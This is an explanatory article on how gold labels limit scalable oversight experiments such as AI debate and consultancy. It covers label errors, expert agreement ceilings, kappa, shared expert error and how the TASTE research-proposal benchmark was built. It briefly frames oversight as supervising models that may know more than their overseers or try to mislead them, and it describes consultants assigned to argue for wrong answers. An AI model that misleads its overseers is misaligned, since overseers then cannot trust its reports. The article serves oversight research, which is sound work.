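# Gold labels for scalable oversight experiments on judgment-heavy tasks

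## What a gold label does in an oversight experiment

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways for people or weaker AI models to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task. Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model knows things its supervisors do not or is trying to mislead them.

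Scalable oversight researchers propose and test protocols, or specific procedures for supervision. In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. The judge is the person or model whose verdicts the protocol should improve, and experimenters usually choose one weaker than the models that argue.

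Most experiments on protocols have the same basic design. The judge answers a set of questions alone, and then a judge of the same kind (often the same one) answers with the protocol's help. The experimenter compares both sets of answers with the gold labels, which are the answers the experiment treats as correct. If the judge matches more gold labels with the protocol than without it, the experimenter attributes the improvement to the protocol.

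Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran this design on nine question-answering tasks, with 128 questions from each and language models as the judges. Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. They warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because their consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the comparison with the unaided judge matters more. Debate improved on the unaided judge in reading tasks where the debaters could see an article and the judge could not, but the gain was small or absent on the other tasks. Each finding is a difference between two scores, and each score counts matches with the labels that came with the datasets.

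### A made-up experiment

Suppose an experimenter has 100 pairs of research proposals and wants to know whether debate helps a judge pick the better proposal in each pair. The judge, a graduate student, reads only the two proposals and gives a verdict, then reads a debate about them and gives a second verdict. A panel of senior researchers has already marked the better proposal in each pair, and those marks are the gold labels.

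Against those labels the student scores 58% alone and 68% after debate. The experimenter writes that debate improves the judge by 10 points.

Without any labels at all, the experimenter could still see that the student changed 26 of the 100 verdicts. What the labels add is the direction of the changes: 18 of them went from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. (If debate only shuffled the student's verdicts at random, a split at least that favourable to debate would still turn up roughly 4% of the time, so a careful experimenter would want more pairs anyway.)

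Now suppose the panel has a weakness for elaborate mathematics. On 12 of the 18 pairs where debate seemed to help, the panel marked the more mathematical proposal, although the plainer one would have led to better research. The debater on the mathematical side made much of the mathematics, and the student came round. Here are the same verdicts, counted against the panel's labels and then against labels with those 12 mistakes put right:

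| Student's verdicts | Panel's labels | 12 labels corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone, right after debate | 50 | 50 |
| Right alone, wrong after debate | 8 | 20 |
| Wrong alone, right after debate | 18 | 6 |
| Wrong alone, wrong after debate | 24 | 24 |
| Score alone | 58% | 70% |
| Score after debate | 68% | 56% |

The 10-point gain has become a 14-point loss, although the student's answers are the same. Five wrong labels in the same place would have erased the gain.

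The panel could have been unanimous on all 12 pairs and still been wrong. Agreement among labellers cannot reveal a shared error, which is a mistake that most of them make in the same direction. Random disagreement on the panel instead limits the score that even the best possible judge could expect.

Whichever column is right, debate moved the student's verdicts towards the panel's in the made-up experiment. This shows that debate helps the student recognise better research only if the panel itself can recognise it.

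### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Mathematics removes most of this trouble. One sample question from Kenton and colleagues asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she can read 8 pages in 20 minutes. She needs 15 periods of 20 minutes, which is five hours. If the label were six hours, anyone could show the mistake with arithmetic, even if a group of professors had agreed on six. Labels like this form an answer key that people can check without relying on anyone's judgment, so the experimenter can give the judge a question that is too hard for it and still know the answer.

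Ready-made labels also make experiments cheap. Bowman and colleagues had people answer practice-exam questions, and questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed, with and without a chat assistant. They scored the answers against the labels that came with the datasets, so they needed no experts. People with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that, because they left out experts, the experiment could not show how well the model might have done with expert users.

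The tasks people most want to supervise better tend to have no answer key. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI Security Institute, follows the alignment researcher Jan Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, have clear evaluation criteria, so success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is any good. Much AI safety research is fuzzy because researchers cannot test a possibly dangerous system where it could do serious harm. They study stand-ins instead, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then have to judge how well the results apply to the real system. Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* raises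 the possibility that fuzzy tasks such as research taste become the bottleneck, even though Claude, Anthropic's model, already writes almost all of the research code.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy. Whether a photograph contains a bus is a fuzzy question because nobody can write down exact criteria for a bus, yet people answer it easily and well, so ten passers-by would produce good gold labels. Bowkis and colleagues therefore define a narrower class, hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, "for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

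Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which 19th-century physicists supposed that light travelled. If an oversight experiment in 1880 had included the question of whether the aether exists, a panel of the best physicists available would have answered yes, with excellent agreement, and any protocol that convinced a judge otherwise would have lost marks. Physicists corrected the error because they kept testing the idea, notably Michelson and Morley in 1887. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that AI alignment research can rely on the same process, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake.

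Oversight protocols matter most on tasks where human judgment makes systematic errors, which are also the tasks where it makes the worst gold labels. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways around this problem. One is to use tasks that a domain expert can supervise easily but a non-expert cannot, with the expert's evaluation standing in for the truth. The other is to use finished research projects whose results came out after the model's training data ends. Where neither is possible, experimenters generally fall back on expert opinion. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) say in *TASTE*, a benchmark of AI safety research proposals, that human judgment has to serve as ground truth on the hardest-to-verify tasks, and that frequent disagreement leaves it unclear what the ground truth should be.

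### Three things a label can stand for

The label "proposal A is better" might record which proposal would turn out better if somebody carried out both, which one competent experts say is better, or just which one some group of people likes more. A judge's score of 70% would mean something different in each case.

Some gold labels record a fact that exists but is hard to reach, as with the COVID-19 claims in Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. One of the claims is that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks do, which is true or false whatever anyone thinks. The labels come from a dataset for which experts checked each claim against scientific journal articles. People gave a verdict before and after a three-round debate between two AI models, and their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among people who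 talked to a single AI consultant instead, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. An accuracy of 70% means that people ended up with a correct belief about seven claims in ten. The experts could have got a claim wrong, but anyone who disputes a label can go back to the articles and argue from them.

TASTE has 92 pairs of proposals, and the gold label for each pair is the preference of an experienced safety researcher. A judge's accuracy on the benchmark is therefore how often it agrees with such a researcher. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers, who took no part in producing the label, match it 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested matched it 60% of the time. They argue that a model able to predict expert judgments could replace some of the feedback that researchers now give each other. But the labels don't show which projects would have succeeded.

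Expert verdicts can often differ from the facts. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of research ideas from published papers, along with results showing which idea did better on a set of benchmarks. They gave 45 of the pairs to researchers in natural language processing, five to a pair, and took the majority vote. The majority picked the better idea for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Individual researchers matched the majority verdict 75.1% of the time, but this figure is inflated because each researcher's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time.

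If an experimenter had used those majority votes as gold labels for which idea works, 23 of the 45 labels would have been wrong. A judge who reproduced the votes perfectly would have scored 100% against the experts and 48.9% against the results. The sample is small, and Wen and colleagues describe it as challenging, so the figure should not be generalized to all research judgment. They also report that people often chose the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one. That looks like the made-up panel's weakness, but a test that includes only pairs where the complex idea lost will exaggerate even a slight preference for complexity.

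The third kind of label records only a preference. A clear example is *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' rankings of AI-generated graphic design (unrelated to the safety benchmark of the same name). The designers agreed with each other about as often as users agree about movies. A judge who matched 70% of their choices would be good at predicting what those designers like. If the designers' clients did the ranking instead, many of the correct answers might change without anyone having made a mistake. Annotators can still be wrong about their own preferences. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) counts an annotation as an error if the annotator who made it later reviews the reasons given for it and no longer thinks they make sense.

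Readers can draw the wrong conclusion when they mistake one kind of label for another. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), who also measure what they call research taste in *TasteVal*, point out that the safety benchmark scores models against expert preferences instead of realized outcomes. In *TasteVal*, a model designs experiments for a fixed coding agent to run and is scored on how well the result performs on hidden test data. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached comparable scores 2.3 times as efficiently in computing time as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Someone who read only the headline results could conclude from *TasteVal* that AI has better research taste than experts, and from the safety benchmark that it has much worse. The labels are only part of the reason, because the tasks and models also differ, and Jaffe and Sherburn say they deliberately chose tasks with quick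 feedback. *SoundnessBench* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison by scoring the same model predictions on the same research proposals against two sets of labels, one derived from peer reviews at the machine learning conference ICLR and the other from fresh expert judgments of the proposals.

The same label can mean different things for different items, and the dataset may not show which meaning applies. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a widely used dataset of mushrooms whose maker took the labels "edible" and "poisonous" from a field guide. Where the guide gave a mushroom's edibility as unknown, the maker sensibly labelled it poisonous, and the dataset does not preserve which mushrooms those were. So some mushrooms are labelled "poisonous" because they are known to be toxic, and others only as a precaution. A model that correctly identified a harmless mushroom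 in the unknown group as edible would lose a point.

### Where the labels come from

Experimenters have several sources of gold labels for tasks without an answer key. In an expert panel, several specialists judge each item, often with discussion, and the experimenter may discard items they remain unsure about. Some projects ask experts to rate arguments or tick off the items of a rubric, so that the label applies to a piece of reasoning instead of a final answer. In sandwiching, the model is better at the task than the judge but worse than the domain specialists who supply the labels. A consensus label combines the verdicts of many people, as when about 49,000 workers from 167 countries confirmed what was in the pictures of the ImageNet dataset. A synthetic label is correct by construction. Högberg and colleagues mention researchers who inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans, so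 they knew where the nodules were. An experimenter can also use a later outcome instead of a verdict, as Wen and colleagues did and as *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) does with another large set of paired ideas. This requires that someone has already carried out both ideas in a pair.

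## How expert disagreement limits measurable accuracy

Expert gold labels are sometimes wrong. When one is, a judge who answers correctly loses a point, and a judge who makes the same mistake as the expert gains one. If both kinds of scoring error happen at random, their effect on the score is easy to calculate.

### The effect of wrong labels on a score

Take a two-way choice, such as which of two research proposals is better, and assume for the moment that one of them really is better. The label is right with probability q and the judge is right with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, both are right with probability pq. They also match when both are wrong, because a two-way choice has only one wrong answer. So:

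measured score = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose q is 0.8, so 80 labels in 100 are right, and a judge is right 60% of the time. The judge matches 48 of the 80 right labels. It also makes mistakes on 8 of the 20 items with wrong labels, and those mistakes match the labels, so it scores 56%. A judge that is right 80% of the time scores 64 + 4, or 68%. A perfect judge contradicts all 20 wrong labels and scores 80%, which is the ceiling on any judge's expected score against these labels.

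If a fraction q of the gold labels on a two-choice task are correct, the label errors multiply every difference in accuracy between judges by 2q − 1. When q is 0.8, this factor is 0.6, so two judges whose true accuracies differ by 20 points differ by only 12 in measured accuracy. When q is 0.5, the factor is zero and every judge scores 50%, however good it is.

Smaller differences take more items to detect. Suppose debate changes the judge's verdict on 30 of every 100 pairs, 25 from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. With correct labels, an experiment needs about 56 pairs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If only 80% of the labels are correct (q = 0.8), the same changes count as 21 gains and 9 losses, and the experiment needs about 160 pairs. The ratio is close to 1/0.6², or 2.8. (It rises to about 3.2 if the judge sees different pairs with and without debate.)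 With 128 pairs, the number of questions Kenton and colleagues used per task, an experiment would detect this gain 99% of the time with correct labels and about 70% of the time with q = 0.8. Failure to find an effect is therefore weaker evidence on a fuzzy task than on a mathematical one.

An experimenter who knows q can recover the judge's true accuracy by solving the formula for p. A score of 68% with q = 0.8 gives (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6, or 80%. If q is unknown, the same 68% could come from a judge who is right 68% of the time and perfect labels, or from a judge who is right 95% of the time and labels that are right 70% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which deals with people auditing AI output, makes the general point that one noisy label per item is not enough to determine accuracy when nobody knows how reliable the labellers are. The auditor needs repeated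 labels or a more carefully checked sample. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, call the reliability of gold labels an often hidden assumption of machine learning evaluation.

*TamilEOT* (2026) is a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn. Each label rests on two sources of evidence. As a check, a listener scored 197 clips and found the labels 99.3% accurate where the sources agreed and 93.5% accurate where they did not. Weighting these figures by how common each case is gives a ceiling of 97.1% on measurable accuracy, and a model that scored much higher would have to be reproducing the labellers' errors. The best model scored 86.13%, so label quality did not limit its score. The listener also made mistakes on three clips, where all seven labellers disagreed with the listener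 and a second listen showed that the labellers were right.

### Estimating the ceiling from agreement

On a task without an answer key, experimenters can't measure q directly, but they can measure the agreement rate, a, which is how often two experts who label the same item independently give the same label. We assume that the experts are interchangeable, meaning that they come from one pool and it makes no difference which of them labels which item.

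On each item, the best possible judge gives the answer more popular with the expert pool, and its chance of matching one expert's label equals the share of the pool that would choose that answer. But very different sets of items can produce the same agreement rate, as in the following two sets with a = 0.68.

In the first set, all experts agree on 36% of the items and split evenly on the rest. Two experts therefore agree on 68% of the items: all of the 36% and, by chance, half of the other 64%. The best possible judge also scores 68%, because it can only guess which label an expert gave on the evenly split items.

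In the second set, every item splits the pool 80 to 20. This happens if each expert independently errs 20% of the time, which is how *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) models noisy annotators. Two experts disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, so they agree on 68% of items. The best judge now scores 80%.

These two cases are the extremes. Let u be the popular answer's lead on an item, so that an 80 to 20 split gives u = 0.6. Two experts agree on that item with probability (1 + u²)/2, and the best judge matches one expert with probability (1 + u)/2. If the agreement rate is a, the average of u² is 2a − 1, while the ceiling depends on the average of u. Since u lies between 0 and 1, its average is between 2a − 1 and √(2a − 1). The ceiling against one expert's label therefore lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

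| Agreement rate of two experts | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

If the 77% human agreement on the safety benchmark *TASTE* were agreement between two interchangeable experts, the highest measurable accuracy on the benchmark would be between 77% and 87%.

A third expert would not narrow the range, because three experts can only split 3–0 or 2–1, and the agreement rate already determines how often each happens. At a = 0.68, all three agree on 52% of items in both sets. At least four experts are needed to tell the sets apart. With five, the panel would be unanimous on 40% of items in the first set and 33% in the second.

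Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, analysed a dataset in which five radiologists each marked 500 chest X-rays for nine findings, with the majority verdict as the gold label. Three held-out radiologists, who had not contributed to the labels, matched the gold label 95% of the time where the five were unanimous and 63% of the time where they split 3–2. If all the X-rays were equally hard and each radiologist were right 95% of the time, a new radiologist would still match a 3–2 majority about 90% of the time. So the items differ widely in difficulty, and the ceiling on measurable accuracy is well below the top of its possible range.

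The contested items also obscured a real difference between people and AI models. On unanimous X-rays, the radiologists identified support devices such as tubes and pacemakers with an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged). GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 0.20 lower. On X-rays with a 3–2 split, the radiologists fell to 0.72, and the models, at about 0.76, appeared to beat them. Averaging over all items can make a weak system look like an expert. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement. An oversight experiment could do the same with its judges, since a protocol is unlikely to show any effect on items where the expert labels were close to random.

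### Several experts per item

Asking more experts and taking the majority answer can reduce label errors. If each expert is independently right with probability 0.8, a majority of three is right when all three are (0.512) or when exactly two are (0.384), for a total of 0.896. A majority of five is right with probability 0.942. The table shows how this affects the measured accuracy of a judge whose real accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The last two columns give the number of items needed as a multiple of the number needed with an answer key.

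| Experts per item | Labels that are right | Measured rise | Items needed | Expert verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 100% | 60% to 80% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 56% to 68% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 58% to 74% | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 59% to 77% | 1.3 | 6.4 |

Having more experts label each item raises the ceiling on measurable accuracy, but detecting the same gain takes fewer expert verdicts when each label goes to a new item. If experts' time is the main expense, an experimenter who only wants to know whether debate helps should get one label per item. Panels make sense when items are scarce, or when human judges have to follow a long debate about each one. Several experts should still label at least some of the items, because the experimenter can't estimate the ceiling without knowing how often experts agree.

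All of this assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent. Suppose that all experts make the same mistake on 10% of items, perhaps because they learned the same rule of thumb, and that on the other 90% each is independently right eight times in nine. Each expert is still right 80% of the time, but a majority of three is right 86.9% of the time, a majority of five 89.0%, and no panel of any size can exceed 90%. Two of these experts agree on 82% of items, compared with 68% for two experts with the same accuracy whose mistakes are independent. An experimenter who chose the pool with the higher agreement rate would therefore get less accurate panels.

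Taking a majority vote also doesn't raise measurable accuracy on items where the whole pool splits evenly, because the majority is equally likely to favor either answer. In the set with 36% unanimous items, the ceiling stays at 68% for a panel of any size.

Real annotators share some of their errors. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) asked ten online workers to name the most common colour or the most common shape in computer-generated images with known answers. On average, a worker was right about the colour 83.6% of the time, and 85.0% of the time when a second worker was also right. For shapes, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%.

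Xu and colleagues also prove a bound that allows for errors of this sort. If one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, then both are right with probability at least q², where q is the annotators' average accuracy. They agree whenever both are right, so the agreement rate a is at least q². Average accuracy is therefore at most √a, or 82% at a = 0.68. This is only an upper limit, since annotators who agree on everything could have any accuracy.

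### Why an expert's own score is not the ceiling

Researchers have often treated agreement between people as the upper limit on a machine's accuracy. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for instance, is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. This is wrong in general, as the set of items on which experts split 80 to 20 shows. Two experts agree with each other on these items 68% of the time, but a judge who always gives the popular answer matches an expert 80% of the time. Two experts agree less often because either of them may give the less popular answer, which the judge never does.

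Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random according to the same probabilities. A simple model was trained on 1,000 of their labels, and then the model and both annotators labelled 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the annotators had an average F1 of 0.58 against each other, and the model had 0.67 against the annotators. The model could still score higher when the two annotators had different thresholds, but it scored lower when it was missing too much of the information they used. Agreement between annotators was a fair predictor of the model's score, with a correlation of 0.48, which may be why many people took it for a limit.

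In *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems*, a paper on assigning billing codes to medical records, one annotator's codes agreed more closely with the computer system's (F1 78.0) than with those of the two other annotators (74.0 and 65.6). The annotator's F1 against the majority label was 83.7, but the annotator's own vote counted toward that label. The paper suggests that a fourth annotator, who knew what majority labels look like but had no vote on them, would give a better estimate of the limit on measurable accuracy.

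An oversight experiment can therefore correctly find that a judge matches expert labels more often than individual experts do. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model is more accurate than the average annotator if it matches the combined labels more often than √a. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy was 90.4%, and a language model from 2020 matched the combined labels 91.9% of the time.

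Their test also assumes that, where the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the error. A system that has learned from the same labellers may well violate this assumption. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports models that score above the usual level of agreement (82% to 88%) on whether a recording of brain activity is abnormal. It attributes this to the dataset having been labelled by a single team, whose judgment a model can learn to replicate. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) similarly warns that a classifier that does better than a reasonable model of a human may only be learning the noise in the dataset. For an oversight experiment, this means not training the judge, or any AI that advises it, on the gold labels or on other labels by the same experts.

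### Graded ratings and chance agreement

Many experiments ask experts for a grade, say from 1 to 10, and correlate the judge's grades with theirs. Experts' grades vary partly because the proposals differ in quality and partly because experts are inconsistent. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from real differences in quality. If it is 0.5, the grades of two experts correlate at 0.5. *Lexical selection in the semantically blocked cyclic naming task*, a psychology paper, states that the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A perfect judge has a reliability of 1 because its grades contain no noise, so the ceiling on its correlation with one expert is the square root of the experts' reliability, which here is √0.5, or 0.71.

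Averaging the grades of k experts increases reliability. Charles Spearman and William Brown published the formula independently in 1910:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of one expert. Starting from 0.5, three experts reach 0.75 and five reach 0.83, which gives ceilings of 0.87 and 0.91. If the experimenter already has a panel, there is a shortcut that *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* applies to brain scans. The experimenter splits the ratings into two halves, correlates them, and uses the formula with k = 2 to get the reliability of the whole. If the average grades of two groups of three experts correlate at 0.6, all six together have a reliability of 1.2/1.6 = 0.75.

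The formula again assumes that each expert's deviations are independent. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that this assumption fails for ratings of emotional-support conversations. The correlation between human raters levels off at about 0.45, and their disagreements follow identity and culture, so adding raters does not average them away. When Huang and colleagues used AI models as raters instead, scores from different models varied about 15 times as much as scores from repeated runs of one model, so asking the same rater again adds much less information than asking a different one.

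When experimenters score a judge by its distance from the experts' grades instead of by its accuracy, the ceiling on accuracy becomes a minimum achievable loss. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) puts this minimum at 0.126 against one rater's first ratings of philosophical critiques and 0.079 against the same rater's double-checked ratings.

Experts can also agree by luck, which inflates raw agreement rates. If two experts each approve 90% of proposals at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than luck and 1 means perfect agreement. If two experts with these approval rates agree on 86% of proposals, kappa is 0.04/0.18, or 0.22.

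In pairwise comparisons, the experimenter can shuffle which proposal comes first. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa equals 2a − 1, the quantity under the square root in the agreement bound. If a = 0.68, kappa is 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and the ceiling is at most (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8.

Kappa can also be very low when experts rarely disagree. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated test questions, three annotators gave each Danish item one of two labels. Pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was only 0.25. These figures imply that one label made up only about 8% of the total. Reporting only the 89% would make the labels seem too reliable, because always choosing the common label would also match an annotator about 92% of the time. The 0.25 alone would make disagreement seem common, and its confidence interval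 was wide enough to include zero. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures, therefore recommends reporting confidence intervals and examining where the disagreements fall.

Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that works with any number of experts, missing ratings and graded scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose the average squared difference is 1 between two experts' grades for the same proposal and 2.5 between two grades picked at random from the whole dataset. Alpha is then 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6.

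A common convention counts an agreement coefficient of 0.8 or higher as good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 as tolerable. *SemClinBr*, a paper on annotated Portuguese clinical notes, cites these thresholds along with evidence that machine learning can cope with less reliable labels and that reaching 0.8 does not guarantee a good result. For AI evaluations, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by the UK AI Security Institute and others, recommends having several people label anything subjective and reporting Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. It describes one careful person as enough for objective features.

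### Legitimate disagreement

The calculations so far treat disagreement as noise. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects that machine learning projects try to minimise variation between labellers because they assume a ground truth exists, and so neglect variation that comes from subjectivity or from questions with several plausible answers. Judgments of research proposals seem likely to vary for these reasons. One expert may prefer a safe, useful project and another a long shot, without either having misread the proposals.

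In a hypothetical pool of perfectly consistent experts, 60% favour safe projects and 40% favour long shots. The two camps choose the same proposal on half of the pairs and opposite ones on the other half. Two randomly chosen experts agree on 76% of pairs. The best judge sides with the larger camp on contested pairs, so it scores 100% on the uncontested pairs and 60% on the contested ones, or 80% overall.

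The ceiling still exists, and it falls within the range consistent with the agreement rate (76% to 86%). It limits how well anyone can predict the verdict of an expert about whom they know nothing. But the 20 points between the ceiling and 100% no longer represent mistakes, and the judge would score 100% if it knew which camp the expert belonged to. No label is wrong, so correcting the score for wrong labels makes no sense. Larger panels would raise the ceiling towards 100%, but only by outvoting the 40% more consistently, not by improving the quality of the labels. If neither proposal is better, the experimenter can claim only that a protocol helps people predict these experts' verdicts.

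One way to find out whether experts disagree because of stable differences of opinion or because of carelessness, which varies from day to day, is to ask the same expert twice. The disagreement deconvolution, a method by Hashimoto, Bernstein and their co-authors (2021), separates stable opinions from noise by estimating how consistent each annotator is. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* offers a diagnostic for whether a labelling task behaves as if it had one shared truth or as if annotators differed in systematic ways. The answer affects whether it makes sense to combine labels or to model each annotator separately.

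Asking experts to label the same items again sometimes reveals a lot of noise. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the annotator who provided the reference labels sorted images into visibility classes such as clear, cloudy and obscured. Three months later, the same annotator relabeled 232 of the images and changed 54% of the exact labels, a result that disagreement between people cannot explain. But among images given a visibility class both times, 94% stayed within one class of the original, and 89% stayed in the same group when the classes were reduced to good and poor. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* concludes that labels should be only as fine as the measured agreement supports. If experts cannot reproduce their own grades from 1 to 10, an experimenter might still get usable gold labels by having them choose between "worth funding" and "not worth funding".

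### Shared error

Disagreement is a sign of uncertainty, but errors that all experts share produce no disagreement. Suppose all experts give the same wrong labels on 20% of items and correct labels on the rest. Kappa and alpha are 1, a held-out expert from the same pool matches every label, and the agreement bound puts the accuracy ceiling at 100%. Against these labels, a perfect judge scores 80%, while a judge that imitates the experts, including their mistakes, scores 100%.

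As long as the judge's own mistakes are unrelated to the experts', the formula from the start of this section still holds with q = 0.8, and the only harm is that gains look smaller than they are. The experimenter does not know this, because the experts' perfect agreement suggests that q is 1. Things get much worse when a protocol brings the judge closer to the experts' mistakes, as debate did in the made-up experiment with the mathematical proposals. Compare two protocols, starting from a judge who is right 60% of the time on every kind of item:

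| | Right where the experts are right | Right where the experts are wrong | True accuracy | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| Protocol A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Protocol B | 80% | 30% | 70% | 78% |

Protocol A improves the judge's reasoning on all items, while Protocol B teaches the judge to think like the experts. Protocol B's true accuracy is 10 points lower than Protocol A's, but its measured accuracy is 10 points higher, so collecting more items would only make the experimenter more confident in the wrong ranking.

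Annotators can agree with each other often and still be wrong about half the time. In *Assessing the difficulty of annotating medical data in crowdworking*, non-experts judged whether a medical record looked more like that of an ill person or a healthy one. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.593, which for this two-way choice means that two annotators agreed roughly 80% of the time. Their answers were correct 437 times and incorrect 433 times.

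## Expert panels: discussion, confidence and discarded items

Experts who judge a fuzzy task separately may agree barely more often than chance. When ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals on their own for the benchmark *TASTE*, they preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time. Held-out researchers, however, match the gold labels in the finished benchmark 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues achieved this higher figure by having the researchers confer, asking how confident they were, and discarding most of the verdicts.

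### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues used a language model to write the proposals. They started with 93 project proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from these to questions that might have prompted them, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test never tried. The model then drafted 80 new proposals for each of the 45 questions they kept. AI graders and a curating agent cut these to three per question, or 135 in all, partly by favouring proposals that resembled the human-written ones. Experts agree most easily when some items are plainly bad, and this selection had removed many of the bad ones. About 72% of the researchers' scores were a 2 or a 3 on a five-point scale.

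The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. For each question, four of them individually read the three proposals and gave each one an overall score, where 1 meant a typical language-model idea and 5 an idea at the level of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence on the question as weak, medium or strong. They were encouraged to call two proposals roughly equal when unsure, and told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question.

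The four experts then split into two pairs. Partners talked through their disagreements, and each entered revised scores. The two pairs never discussed the question together, so either pair could serve as held-out experts for the other.

In the final step, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence in the revised scores for both and had placed them at least two points apart. The two proposals could come from different questions because every proposal was scored on the same scale. This filter left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to 10 pairs reduced the set to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

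The gold label for each pair is therefore one researcher's preference. The researcher's partner influenced it only through conversation, and the opposing pair did not influence it.

The schedule gave each researcher 90 minutes of solo work and 60 minutes of discussion for every five questions, or half an hour per question. With four researchers on each of 45 questions, that comes to 90 hours of expert time, about an hour for each label kept.

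### Agreement at each stage

The table shows how often a researcher's preference matched the preferences of the opposing pair. It leaves out ties.

| Verdicts counted | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, solo scores, any confidence | 53% | 328 |
| Same question, solo scores, strong confidence | 59% | 70 |
| Same question, revised scores, any confidence | 49% | 285 |
| Same question, revised scores, strong confidence | 68% | 58 |
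| Same question, revised, strong, two-point gap | 83% | 18 |
| Different questions, revised, strong, two-point gap | 79% | 135 |
| Final benchmark | 77% | 85 |

Discussion by itself did not raise agreement. Across all confidence levels, the revised scores did slightly worse than the solo ones, and the improvement appears only among researchers who felt confident after talking. Discussion may have helped people notice which of their opinions were firm, or the improvement may be due to chance. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would be 56% to 80% for the 68% figure and 47% to 71% for the 59% figure. The 68% is also the highest of the six combinations of confidence level and stage.

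Seven researchers had at least one strong revised preference on proposals for the same question, and agreement rose for all seven. Baig and colleagues take this as support for the method. But six of the seven researchers contributed between two and eight comparisons each. The seventh, R1, contributed 30 of the 58, and R1's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%.

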